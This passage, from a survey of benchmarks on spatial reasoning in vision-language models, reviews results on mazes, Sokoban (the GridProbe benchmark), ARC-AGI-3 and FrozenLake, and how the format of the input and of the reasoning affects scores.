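Einarsson ran the same mazes with the same numbers but gave the instructions in Icelandic, so the language of the prompt is one more choice of format. The largest maze solved shrank from 12×12 to 8×8 for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 11×11 to 8×8 for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference is clear across all the models together, but not for any single one after correction for multiple comparisons. Einarsson takes the result as a sign that spatial reasoning in these models grows out of patterns in language, but the models may simply have followed Icelandic instructions less well.

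*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests state tracking. The model reads a board of about 250 cells, the rules, and a list of events, such as moving objects until something blocks them or growing a region by one layer. It then writes out the entire final board without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the six models tested, got 95% of the boards right after one event and 13% after 64. All six models copied the board almost perfectly when there were no events to apply, so reading the text was not the problem.

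A small, steady error rate is enough to explain this steep drop. A model that handles each event correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get 64 in a row right about 14% of the time. Even after 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol got 82% of the individual cells right on average, compared with 51% for copying the starting board.

Other text-only grid tests are now largely solved. Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial* moves and rotates a board and the particles on it up to 200 times, then asks about a particle's position or direction. GPT-5.4 scores 99%, o3 scored 77%, and most older models scored below 50%. Snorkel AI has archived the benchmark. Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every navigation question correctly, including those where "left" and "right" depend on which way the agent is facing. When the task also required recognising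 block structures and saying where one stood relative to another, the model's spatial terms overlapped with the correct ones by only 62%.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore already follow one agent or particle through a long list of moves. GPT-5.6 Sol still had trouble keeping a whole board correct in October 2026, though a newer model or one that can run code may do much better.

### When the picture beats the text

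On ARC-AGI-3, a plain picture can be enough to beat the text, whereas on SPaRC the picture also needed printed coordinates. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games on a 64×64 board of coloured cells, where the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the benchmark lets testers send images, symbol grids, summaries of objects or lists of changes. A full board written as text is 4,096 integers.

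Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in four ways:

| What the model received, October 2026 | Actions used |
|---|---|
| 4,096 integers | 200–300, level not solved |
| Picture | 12–24 |
| Picture and a written description of its structure | 12 |
| The same, and the ability to run Python code | 6 |
| Human baseline | about 10 |

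Banwait concludes that perception, not planning, determines how well models do on ARC-AGI-3. The table is weak evidence for this because it covers only one trial per format on one level. It also reports ranges where a single trial should give a single number, and the paper doesn't explain them.

In a second experiment, on a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone but won in six actions when it also got a briefing on what each object was and did. The briefing explained the rules of the game, which no picture shows, so the improvement wasn't only in perception. When Banwait ran a full agent on all 25 public games, it averaged 63.5 with automatic descriptions and maps of the board, and 59.4 without them. That four-point gain is small, perhaps because the agent could write code to analyse the integers itself. The two runs may also have differed in other settings.

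*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, also from all 25 public games. The benchmark's score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with first-time human players. A model that uses twice as many actions as they do on a level earns a quarter of the credit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 in the organisers' setup, which uses text grids. When Han and colleagues replaced the grids with pictures, it scored 47.32.

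They then built a better setup that stores every frame and lets the model call up old ones and zoom in. In this setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.00 with pictures and did about as well with text grids, so the earlier 34-point advantage of pictures almost disappeared. It used slightly more actions with text.

The likely reason is that a board takes about 4,000 tokens as text but about 308 as a picture, so a 200,000-token context has room for 50 text boards or 650 pictures. In the organisers' setup, the model can receive up to seven frames after a single action, and text frames would soon push everything it had learned out of the context. A setup that keeps the old frames available removes most of this disadvantage. Letting the model request exact pixel values alongside the pictures still raised its score from 94.10 to 99.00.

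### What a text-minus-image score can show

The gap between a model's text and image scores depends on how both the text and the picture are formatted. For Qwen 3.5 397B on the same SPaRC puzzles, the text score is 23.6 points higher than the image score with the original picture and 33.6 points higher with a blank margin, but 10.4 points lower when the picture has coordinates and words. Kaesberg and colleagues used one text version throughout, and a version with coordinates beside every symbol might have changed all three gaps.

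A high score in any format shows that the model can do the part of the task that format leaves to it. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 98.0% on VSP's mazes when given them as text. A low text score is much less informative. Llama 3.1 8B navigated poorly with a symbol grid but fairly well with coordinates, so a researcher who had tried only the grid would have blamed its planning.

The gap between picture and text also reflects several skills unless the two versions require the same work apart from seeing. An adjacency list spares the model counting and checking for walls as well as seeing, so comparing it with a picture overstates the difficulty of seeing. Comparing neighbouring rows of the format table is more precise. Comparing a character grid with a list of coordinates isolates counting, and comparing a list of coordinates with an adjacency list isolates checking for walls.

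Even then, the result applies only to the way the board was drawn. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's gap on VSP's mazes, for example, was measured with cartoon tiles, and plainer drawings of such mazes raised other models' scores.

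## GridProbe: finding the stage at which a model fails

A gap between text and image scores shows that a model loses something between the picture and the plan, but not at which stage. GridProbe, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, splits a puzzle into stages and asks about each stage twice, once with a picture of the board and once with a text grid. Zhang and colleagues used the answers to identify one main weakness in each of seven models, then trained some models on a single stage to see whether their play improved.

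### Sokoban and its deadlocks

Most of the tests use Sokoban, the puzzle of pushing boxes onto goal cells without ever pulling them. A push moves one box by one cell and works only if the cell behind the box is free. In GridProbe's text grids, # is a wall, an underscore is floor, $ is a box, a full stop is a goal and @ is the player. A small level might look like this:

```
######
#____#
#_$__#
#@__.#
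#____#
######
```

Rows and columns count from 1 and include the outer wall, so the player is at row 4, column 2 and the box is at row 3, column 3. The shortest solution takes six moves: up, right, right, up, right, down. The second and third moves push the box to the right-hand wall, and the last one pushes it down onto the goal.

If the player goes right and then up instead, the box moves to row 2, against the top wall. To push it back down, the player would have to stand inside the wall, and row 2 has no goal, so the level is lost after two moves. This is a deadlock, a position from which no sequence of moves can solve the level. Mazes have no deadlocks because the player can always walk back.

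*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) classes Sokoban as PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every level quickly. But the levels in GridProbe are small enough for a solver to handle. The level generator starts from a solved board and pulls the boxes away from the goals, so every level has a solution.

The main test has 225 levels, 25 for each combination of three board sizes (6×6, 8×8 and 10×10) and one, two or three boxes. For each level, the solver finds a solution with the fewest pushes, and the model may use up to three times as many moves. Any plan within that limit counts if it gets every box onto a goal. In the single-turn setting, the model gives the whole plan in one answer. In the interactive setting, it gives up to three moves at a time and sees the new board before continuing.

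### The four probes

The probes test the skills that a plan depends on:

| Probe | Question | Answer on the board above | Score for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | What is in the marked cell? | box, if the mark is on the box | 20% |
| Localization | Which row and column is the marked cell in? | row 3, column 3 | under 3% |
| Single move | Where is the player, what does this move do, and where does the player end up? | "right": starts at (4, 2), walks, ends at (4, 3) | 20% |
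| State tracking | Where is the player after each of these moves? | up, right, right: (3, 2), (3, 3), (3, 4) | under 3% |

When the grid is a picture, a magenta dot marks the cell. When it is text, the model gets a second grid of the same shape with an X in that cell. The state-tracking lists have 5 to 20 moves, and their boards have row and column numbers along the edges so that a model doesn't lose points for miscounting cells.

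The board above shows how one misreading can cause errors in the later stages. A model that places the player one row too high, at row 3, column 2, will predict that "right" pushes the box, when the player actually moves without pushing it. If it plans from there, it will leave out the first "up" and answer right, right, up, right, down. From the true position, those moves take the player to the goal cell without touching the box.

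According to the supplement by Zhang and colleagues, the probes use boards from the same generator as the main task, though they also describe them less precisely as the same boards. The supplement lists 120 boards for the first two probes, 47 for single moves, 120 for tracking and 225 for solving. So the benchmark compares a model's average scores across stages, and can't always be used to trace a failed level to a misread cell. The picture and text versions of each board match exactly.

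### From scores to a diagnosis

Zhang and colleagues combine the visual cost (text score minus picture score) with the text scores in three rules, applied in this order:

1. If the model's accuracy on single moves, with text input, is not significantly above 40%, its main weakness is rule application.
2. If it passes that check, but has a significant visual cost on recognition or localization and also on interactive solving, its main weakness is perception.
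3. Otherwise, its main weakness is planning.

There are 60 questions for each of the five outcomes, and three of the outcomes are blocked moves: walking into a wall, pushing a box that is against a wall, and pushing a box that is against another box. A model that never predicts a blocked move can therefore score at most 40%. In the maze version, only one of the three outcomes is blocked, so the threshold is 66.7%.

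"Significantly above" means that the whole 95% confidence interval lies above the threshold. The exact threshold hardly matters on Sokoban, because the intervals of the four models that fail end at 36.2% or lower, and those of the three that pass start at 76.5% or higher.

Rule application comes first because a model that can't apply the rules to a text grid would fail even if it perceived images perfectly. The second rule uses the interactive task because many models score close to zero when they must give the whole plan at once.

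### Seven models

Each cell gives the accuracy with pictures, then with text:

| Sokoban (%), picture / text, November 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | MiniCPM-V 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 100 / 99.6 | 94.3 / 98.3 | 44.2 / 75.8 | 62.1 / 27.5 | 20.0 / 26.7 | 24.2 / 24.2 | 45.4 / 19.2 |
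| Localization | 97.0 / 100 | 89.7 / 99.2 | 23.3 / 83.3 | 29.6 / 81.2 | 5.8 / 24.6 | 11.2 / 24.6 | 0.8 / 4.2 |
| Single move | 100 / 100 | 99.4 / 98.2 | 50.0 / 81.0 | 28.7 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 30.0 | 20.7 / 22.0 | 19.7 / 20.3 |
| State tracking | 100 / 99.2 | 87.9 / 86.7 | 43.1 / 60.4 | 1.7 / 2.9 | 1.9 / 30.0 | 0.8 / 2.5 | 0.2 / 0 |
| Solving, single-turn | 82.2 / 80.0 | 61.8 / 66.2 | 1.3 / 8.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.9 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
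| Solving, interactive | 87.1 / 84.0 | 81.3 / 85.3 | 5.8 / 32.4 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 5.3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Main weakness | planning | planning | perception | rules | rules | rules | rules |

(Gemini and GPT-6.1 answered the single-move and tracking questions only on 6×6 and 8×8 boards.)

The five open models all solve almost no tasks when they must answer from pictures in a single response, but their probe scores differ widely, which success rates alone would not show.

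#### Planning: Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1

No probe tests planning directly, so this diagnosis rests on ruling out the other stages. The interactive results support it. Across picture and text input, the two models together failed 140 episodes, 131 of which ended in a deadlock. GPT-6.1 also gets worse as boxes are added. From pictures it solved 59 of 75 levels with one box and 34 of 75 with three, and from text it solved 58 and 40.

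Another possible explanation is that models lose count over a long plan. Monti and colleagues gave reasoning models text corridors with a single box, where they only had to work out how many steps to take. Accuracy fell once the solution passed about 25 moves, and Monti and colleagues suspect that the models miscounted the corridor. Miscounting may explain part of GPT-6.1's trouble in the single-turn setting, since it gains 19.5 points when it can see the board again every few moves, compared with 4.9 for Gemini. Miscounting can't easily explain the interactive deadlocks, which happen with a fresh board in view.

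#### Perception: Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking

This model applies the rules well to text but is often wrong about where things are in a picture. Of its wrong answers about single moves from pictures, 78% also gave a wrong starting position for the player. Its most common new mistake was to predict a plain walk when a wall or a box was in the way.

The model's failed plans also change with the input. With pictures, its plan never pushed a box in 85 of the 225 levels, as in the misread example above. With text, this happened in only 30 levels, but deadlocks rose from 46 to 82. When the model can read the board, it more often reaches the boxes but pushes them into the wrong places.

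#### Rules: the other four

The name of this weakness is misleading for three of the four models. A move's result depends on what is in the next two cells in that direction. Zhang and colleagues repeated the questions without the board and instead stated what those two cells contain. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct then scored 98.3%, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct 96.3% and InternVL3.5-8B 89.0%. These three models can apply the rules but can't find the right two cells in a text grid. MiniCPM-V 4.6 still failed, scoring 22.7%.

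The diagnosis may also depend on whether a model can reason before it answers. All the prompts ask for the answer "with no explanation". The Thinking model reasons first anyway, but the two Qwen Instruct models and MiniCPM answer directly. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a text-only relative, on single moves, and it scored 85.7% with reasoning on and 22.3% with it off. That drop is almost the same as the gap between the two Qwen3-VL-8B models. On MazeBench, GPT-5.5's performance also depended on reasoning. So the Instruct models' failure to apply rules could be mostly due to answering without reasoning first. This doesn't explain every case, since InternVL3.5 did reason on these questions and still scored only 30.0%.

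### The ruler

Zhang and colleagues found the perception problem by printing row numbers to the left of the board and column numbers above it, without changing the cells. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's localization from 23.3% to 75.4%, and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's from 29.6% to 88.8%. The models can read printed numbers but can't reliably count rows and columns.

The ruler also helped Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solve more puzzles, raising its success rate from 5.8% to 18.7% on the interactive Sokoban levels and from 13.8% to 38.7% on the single-turn mazes. This closes about half of the gap between image and text input on Sokoban and 71% of it on the mazes, without any training.

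On the SPaRC line puzzles, edge numbers alone raised the largest model's score by only 2 points, but they became useful once the start and exit also had letter labels. GridProbe's magenta dot already marks the relevant cell, which may be why the numbers help on their own in the localization probe.

Other studies found similar trouble with counting cells. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reported that models could not count the rows and columns of chess, Go, Sudoku and xiangqi boards. *Seeing Without Understanding* found that models that misread a game board tended to shift neighbouring pieces in the same direction, as would happen if they had miscounted a column.

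In GridProbe, the Thinking model gives the correct row and column 83.3% of the time from text, in the same answer format, so its main problem can't be that it sees the cell but fails to express its position as numbers. Answer format can affect accuracy, though. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL-4B which of nine places in a photograph held an object. It was right 68.5% of the time when the choices were in words and 20.0% when they were pixel coordinates.

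#### Flat colours and no lines

Stronger models have the same weakness on some drawings. GPT-6.1 located 97.5% of the marked cells on maze boards with textured tiles and grid lines. On maze boards with flat colours and no lines, it located 43.3%, and adding the ruler raised this to 88.8%. Without lines or texture, neighbouring floor cells merge into one patch, so the model has to judge by distance alone how many cells the patch contains.

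Adding lines alone raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's localization on textured boards only from 13.8% to 23.3%. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) also found that lines barely helped. It asked three leading models to copy 15×15 black-and-white grids from pictures. The models got 84–91% of the cells right when the cells were printed as # and full stops, but only 66–73% when they were black and white squares. A copy with no black cells would have scored around 73%, because about 60 of the 225 cells were black on average. Printing a 0 or 1 inside each square recovered much of the lost accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking. Like the ruler, the digits let the models read instead of counting.

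"Perception" may also be too broad a word for what goes wrong. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from a different group, asked models to copy grids of three colours. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct got 35% of the cells right on 12×12 grids, hardly better than guessing. But a small network trained to read the output of the model's frozen vision encoder, the part that processes the image, recovered every cell, even at 32×32. The encoder had kept the layout, and the information was lost later, either on the way into the language model or when the model wrote its answer. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking has the same architecture, so its failures may begin at the same point.

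### An easier game shows a larger visual cost

The maze version keeps the tiles and the questions but has no boxes. Planning is easier, and the visual cost of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is much larger:

| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, 2026 | Solved from text (%) | Solved from pictures (%) | Visual cost (points) | Share of the text score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, single-turn | 8.9 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 85% |
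| Sokoban, interactive | 32.4 | 5.8 | 26.6 | 82% |
| Maze, single-turn | 48.9 | 13.8 | 35.1 | 72% |
| Maze, interactive | 84.4 | 46.7 | 37.7 | 45% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that failures of planning hide failures of perception. A model that solves 8.9% of the levels from text can't lose more than 8.9 points when given pictures instead. A researcher who had tested only single-turn Sokoban would have seen a drop of 7.6 points and thought that perception hardly mattered.

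The model locates marked cells no worse on the maze (27.1%) than on Sokoban (23.3%). As a share of the text score (last column, calculated from the others), the loss shrinks as the game gets easier. That makes sense, because one misread cell can ruin a long Sokoban plan for good, while a player in an interactive maze can see the mistake on the next board and turn round. The loss in points from visual input is therefore hard to interpret without the text score.

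### Testing the diagnosis by training

If Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking fails because it misreads boards, teaching it to read boards should also improve the later stages. Zhang and colleagues made 20,000 training questions with pictures, none of which involved a move, a rule or a plan. In 60% of them the model had to give the content and position of a marked cell, in 20% it had to say what was at a given position, and in 20% it had to copy the whole board as text.

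GridProbe trained only the vision encoder and the projector, which passes the encoder's output to the language model. The language model stayed frozen, so any improvement in solving had to come from better input to it.

| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (%) | Pictures, before | Pictures, after | Text, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 23.3 | 90.8 | 83.3 |
| Single move | 50.0 | 89.3 | 81.0 |
| State tracking | 43.1 | 67.9 | 60.4 |
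| Sokoban, single-turn | 1.3 | 10.2 | 8.9 |
| Sokoban, interactive | 5.8 | 20.4 | 32.4 |
| Maze, single-turn | 13.8 | 67.1 | 48.9 |

The model saw no mazes in training. It now solves more mazes from pictures than from text, probably because it still miscounts in text grids. It locates about 78% of the marked cells in text grids, compared with 95.4% in pictures.

After training, the model solved 46 interactive Sokoban levels, up from 13. Episodes that ran out of moves or turns fell from 55 to 24, which accounts for nearly all of the gain. Deadlocks hardly changed, falling from 157 to 155, so the trained model fails mainly at planning.

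#### The same data on a model with a different weakness

Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, one of the models that fail on rules, learned to locate every marked cell after training on the same 20,000 questions, but its accuracy on single moves stayed at 20.7%. Training on 20,000 single-move questions in text raised its accuracy from 22.0% to 98.7% in text, but only to 44.7% with pictures. After both kinds of training, it got 84.3% of single moves right with pictures, but it tracked only 1.5% of the move lists correctly, which is the next stage, and solved no levels.

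The two Qwen models differ in their training as well as their weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained the Instruct model's language model and projector, and trained it for longer than the other model. But the difference on single moves is large, as expected from the diagnosis.

To test whether the model had merely learned the question format, they also trained the Instruct model on the same questions with every board written as text. It then located 100% of the cells in text but only 20.8% in pictures, so the gain on pictures comes from training on pictures.

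A second prediction was a weaker test. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, from another model family, passes the rule check and reads pictures badly, but it solves only 3.1% of the interactive levels even from text. Under the criteria, its weakness is therefore planning, and training it to read boards should not help it solve levels. After that training, its localization rose from 16.7% to 92.1%, while the share of levels it solved rose only from 0.9% to 1.8%, as predicted. But with a text score of 3.1%, the prediction could hardly have failed. Mazes would have been a stronger test, but Zhang and colleagues report only Sokoban results for this model.

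#### Training on solutions

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues trained the Thinking model's language model on the task itself, using 8,000 levels with the solver's answers. Interactive success stayed about the same from pictures (5.3%) and fell from 32.4% to 18.7% from text. During training, the model's error on the solution strings kept falling while its success on held-out levels dropped from 7.0% to 3.0%.

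That run used a different part of the model and less data than the board-reading run, so they repeated it with the same modules, number of examples and schedule. The only difference was that the answers were solutions instead of board readings. The model did worse than it had before training, scoring 2.9% on localization (chance level) and 11.1% on single-turn mazes.

The experiment was narrow because it trained the model only to copy finished move strings, without the reasoning that leads to them. Rewarding the model for solving a level, and leaving it to find its own reasoning, could work differently. Training on solutions sometimes works, as the small Qwen model that Xu and colleagues tuned to write out moves found the shortest route on most new frozen lakes.

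*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) found that standard training methods improve a model's reasoning more reliably than its perception. In training on written examples, the main cause was an imbalance between the numbers of reasoning and perception tokens, and giving the perception tokens more weight reduced the gap. Solver solutions are an extreme case because they contain no tokens about what is on the board.

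### Where the gain stops

The board-reading questions used two sets of tile pictures from a single renderer. The further a test is from those pictures, the less the trained model gains, and on some tests it does much worse than before:

| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, pictures (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GridProbe's mazes, tiles used in training | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| Mazes from an outside generator, tiles used in training | 10.7 | 64.0 |
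| Mazes from an outside generator, new tiles | 8.0 | 16.7 |
| VSP mazes | 49.3 | 17.5 |
| VSP, content of a single cell | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| MMStar, a general benchmark of questions about images | 73.2 | 56.0 |

The outside mazes come from the maze-dataset library and have narrow corridors with only one route. With familiar tiles, the model solved almost as many of them from pictures as from text (64.7%). But on routes of 18 moves or more, it solved 17.4% from pictures and 65.2% from text.

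With new tiles, the model located 87.5% of the marked cells on the same mazes but solved only 16.7% of the mazes. Zhang and colleagues argue that solving a maze also requires telling wall tiles from floor tiles along the whole route, which the training taught for only two sets of tiles. This is plausible, but they haven't shown it, because they report only localization for the new tiles, not recognition. The model did transfer to the "unseen game" in the first row, but that game used the same pictures as the training.

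Scores on VSP and MMStar fell because training changed the vision encoder. Every image passes through the encoder, and the training data contained only grid boards, so nothing in the training preserved the model's other visual skills. Text input doesn't pass through the trained part, and text scores on VSP's mazes barely changed, from 98.0% before training to 98.5% after.

Zhang and colleagues fairly call the training a "diagnostic intervention", because it shows that board reading was holding the model back on GridProbe's boards but doesn't produce a better general model. Someone who only wants the model to play interactive Sokoban could print the ruler on the board instead, which gives 18.7% against 20.4% with training and does no harm elsewhere.

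### One weakness per model

Assigning a model a single weakness loses information and sometimes misses the more important problem. InternVL3.5-8B fails the check on single moves in both games, but in the interactive maze it solves 65.8% of the boards from text and 8.9% from pictures. It evidently moves through a maze well enough when the maze is given as text, and its drop of 56.9 points from text to pictures is much larger than that of the model classified as weak on perception. The criteria still classify InternVL3.5-8B as weak on rules because the check on single moves comes first.

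At the other end, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved every interactive maze from both inputs, but its main weakness there is still given as "planning" because the third rule has no option for a model that doesn't fail.

The result also depends on how the board is drawn. GPT-6.1 did the main task on textured tiles with grid lines, which it reads well. Zhang and colleagues don't give its interactive scores on flat boards without lines, where it misplaced more than half of the marked cells in the localization probe. On VSP's photo-realistic blocks, GPT-6.1 did plan worse from images than from text.

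#### A text format that was hard to read

Visual cost uses the text score as a measure of what a model can do when it doesn't have to see. That assumption failed in the recognition probe, where Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct named the right object 62.1% of the time from pictures and only 27.5% from text. The model had to find the X in the second grid and then the same place in the first, which is itself a counting task.

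Zhang and colleagues tried writing the mark inside the board instead, as square brackets around the cell's character. The 240 questions were otherwise the same:

| Recognition (%) | Pictures | Text, X in a second grid | Text, brackets in the board | Visual cost with the second grid | Visual cost with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 62.1 | 27.5 | 85.8 | −34.6 | +23.7 |
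| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 44.2 | 75.8 | 95.8 | +31.6 | +51.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 24.2 | 24.2 | 68.3 | 0.0 | +44.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 20.0 | 26.7 | 78.3 | +6.7 | +58.3 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 45.4 | 19.2 | 43.8 | −26.2 | −1.6 |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. One change of punctuation turns a 35-point advantage for pictures into a 24-point disadvantage. It also shows that two models do much worse with pictures, though they had seemed to do only slightly worse or no worse.

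This does not affect the diagnoses, because the rule check uses the single-move questions, which have no marked cell. The benchmark keeps the second grid so that the text of the board is identical in every task. But the localization probe uses the same second grid, and Zhang and colleagues report the bracket format only for recognition. The text scores for localization may therefore also be too low, especially for the weaker models, and the visual costs calculated from them may be too small.

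## FrozenLake as a test of generalization

GridProbe's board-reading training stopped helping when the pictures changed. Neuhaus and colleagues (2026) kept the visual style and rules the same and changed the boards. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 FrozenLake boards of 3×3 to 6×6 cells, then tested it on larger boards, longer paths and routes with more detours. They compared 15 combinations of how the model read the board and how it wrote its reasoning, and how it wrote its reasoning mattered most.

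### Distance, directions and turns

Because board size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, Neuhaus and colleagues also measure three other things:

```
distance of a board   = the larger of two gaps between player and goal:
                        the gap in rows and the gap in columns

directions of a route = how many of the four directions it uses
turns of a route      = how many moves differ in direction from the move before
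```

For a whole board, each count is the lowest among its shortest routes.

On the 4×4 lake from the first section, the goal is three rows down and three columns to the right, so the distance is 3. All nine shortest routes use two directions, down and right, but they differ in the number of turns. Going down once, right three times, then down twice takes two turns, while alternating down and right takes five. The only two paths with a single turn follow the edges of the board, and both run into a hole, so the board's turn count is 2.

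Goals at the same distance can take different numbers of moves to reach. The goal of the 4×4 lake is at distance 3 and takes six moves, while a goal three cells along the same row as the start is also at distance 3 but takes only three.

A tiny board can still require a detour. This is one of Neuhaus and colleagues' 3×3 examples, in the same letters as before:

```
F G F
F H F
F S H
```

One hole is directly between the player and the goal, and the other is to the player's right. The only shortest route is left, up, up, right. The goal is only two cells away, but the route uses three directions and two turns.

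The training boards contain few cases like this. Of the 1,000 boards, 830 need no more than one turn, and 902 need no more than two directions. Only 11 need all four directions. The shortest route averages 3.5 moves.

No training board has a distance above 5, because that is the most a 6×6 board allows. Neuhaus and colleagues tested each model in four ways:

- The familiar test uses new boards of the training sizes.
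- The larger-board test uses boards from 7×7 to 10×10, with the player and the goal placed at random.
- The distance test uses the same larger sizes, but the distance is always 6 or more.
- The fixed-size test uses only 10×10 boards. For this test they trained separate models on the same 1,000 lakes, each pasted at a random spot on a 10×10 board.

The larger-board test is easier than the board sizes suggest. Even on the 10×10 boards, the average distance from start to goal is only 4.5, so many of the trips would fit on a training board.

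### What the model reads and what it writes

The model reads each lake as a picture, a description in words, a grid of symbols, or a list of coordinates for the player, the goal and the holes. Some versions of the model learn to answer with only the moves, while others learn to reason first, in several styles. In "described steps", the model writes which way leads to the goal, whether a hole blocks it, and which move it will make. In "updated coordinates", it writes the positions of the player, the goal and all the holes after every move.

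The table gives the main results. The last row shows how often a direct route that ignores the holes would succeed, calculated in the same way as for VSP. The calculation uses VSP's 20% chance of a hole for the familiar boards and the study's 10% for the larger ones.

| Accuracy (%), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 2026 | Familiar | Larger boards | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, moves only | 74 | 31 | 1 |
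| Picture, described steps | 80 | 29 | 3 |
| Symbol grid, moves only | 82 | 38 | 1 |
| Symbol grid, described steps and updated grid | 91 | 59 | 41 |
| Coordinates, moves only | 87 | 60 | 7 |
| Coordinates, described steps | 91 | 59 | 9 |
| Coordinates, updated coordinates | 93 | 88 | 75 |
| Coordinates, described steps and updated coordinates | 95 | 92 | 83 |
| The same, with all shortest routes in training | 93 | 95 | 91 |
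| Coordinates, A* search | 98 | 89 | 74 |
| *Direct route that ignores the holes* | *68* | *64* | *44* |

Every version scores between 74% and 98% on familiar boards, but scores on the distance test range from 1% to 91%. Scores on familiar boards are therefore a poor guide to which models have learned something that generalizes.

Most of the gap between 3% and 83% comes from how the models reason, not from whether they see a picture. With coordinates as input and reasoning that only describes the steps, the score is 9%. Adding the updated coordinates to the reasoning raises it to 83%. Neuhaus and colleagues did not train a model to read a picture and then reason in coordinates, so their results don't show how much of that gain would remain if the model had to find the holes in a picture. Li and colleagues' models had to do this, and they often misplaced the holes.

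Holes are not the main problem for the weak versions either. A model that knew only the positions of the player and the goal would pass the distance test 44% of the time, but the moves-only model, which reads exact coordinates, passes 7% of the time. Those coordinates are enough to work out "seven down, two right," but the model can't produce a route that long.

In the fixed-size test, the moves-only model with coordinates solves 43% of the boards at distance 5 but only 1% at distance 6. No training route took the player more than five rows or columns from the start, and the model seems to have learned that as a limit. With described steps and updated coordinates, the score is 74% at distance 5 and 75% at distance 6, then falls to 44% at distance 9.

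Neuhaus and colleagues suggest that rewriting the board helps the model keep track of its progress, and the words help it choose the next move. Lei and colleagues' SVoT similarly benefited from pairing a written check with a new record of the board.

#### More routes for the same boards

Most boards have several correct routes, but the standard training set shows only one. Neuhaus and colleagues kept the same 1,000 boards and added every other shortest route, for a total of 2,756 examples. A board like the 4×4 lake gives nine examples instead of one. The score on the distance test rose from 83% to 91%, and the score for distances 6 to 9 on the fixed-size test rose from 55% to 85%.

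The models also trained for almost three times as many steps, but this alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Doubling or tripling the training time for several other versions barely changed their scores.

### Copying A* search

The A* version learns to write out A*, a search algorithm that refines breadth-first search. Breadth-first search spreads out evenly, while A* keeps a list of cells to visit and always picks the one with the lowest total of moves made so far plus estimated moves remaining, so it searches towards the goal first. On a grid, the usual estimate is the number of rows plus the number of columns left to the goal.

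On the 4×4 lake, the search starts by trying all four moves from row 1, column 1. Left and up leave the board, right is a hole, and down leads to row 2, column 1, which becomes the only cell on the waiting list. In the second step, the model takes that cell off the list and checks its neighbours:

| Move | Leads to | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| left | off the board | skip |
| right | row 2, column 2 | add to the list; reached from row 2, column 1 |
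| up | row 1, column 1 | already visited, skip |
| down | row 3, column 1 | add to the list; reached from row 2, column 1 |

Two cells are now on the list. Each is two moves from the start and four from the goal, so they tie at six, and the model takes the one it added first. When it eventually takes the goal off the list, it follows the "reached from" notes backwards to recover the route.

Every step consists of the same four small checks, so the model never has to judge a whole route at once. But correct A* answers on the distance test are longer, averaging about 2,200 tokens, compared with about 650 for answers that describe steps and update coordinates.

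A* has the best score on familiar boards (98%). It also beats the standard one-route version of the other format on the fixed-size test, scoring 62% against 55% at distances 6 to 9, but does worse on the distance test, scoring 74% against 83%. Writing out a proper algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee better results on bigger boards.

### What board size hides

A score of 89% on larger boards is not strong evidence that a model can plan. About 90% of the boards in the standard size tests need at most two directions, as in training, and only 13 of the 2,000 need all four. Neuhaus and colleagues built separate test sets of boards that need three or four directions, or five to eight turns.

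| Accuracy (%), 7×7 to 10×10 boards | Standard set | Three directions | Four directions | Five turns | Eight turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* search | 89 | 48 | 17 | 11 | 1 |
| Described steps and updated coordinates | 92 | 22 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The same, up to three routes per board | 95 | 37 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| A* search, after 1,000 more boards | 90 | 72 | 55 | 52 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, not tuned | 89 | 63 | 42 | 44 | 24 |

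The first three rows would be hard to distinguish using only the standard set. On boards that need four directions, A* is eight times as accurate as described steps and updated coordinates, but it still fails on five out of every six boards.

On boards no bigger than those in training, A* solves 98% of the standard set, 52% of the boards that need moves in four directions and 10% of those that need eight turns, so board size isn't the cause of the drop.

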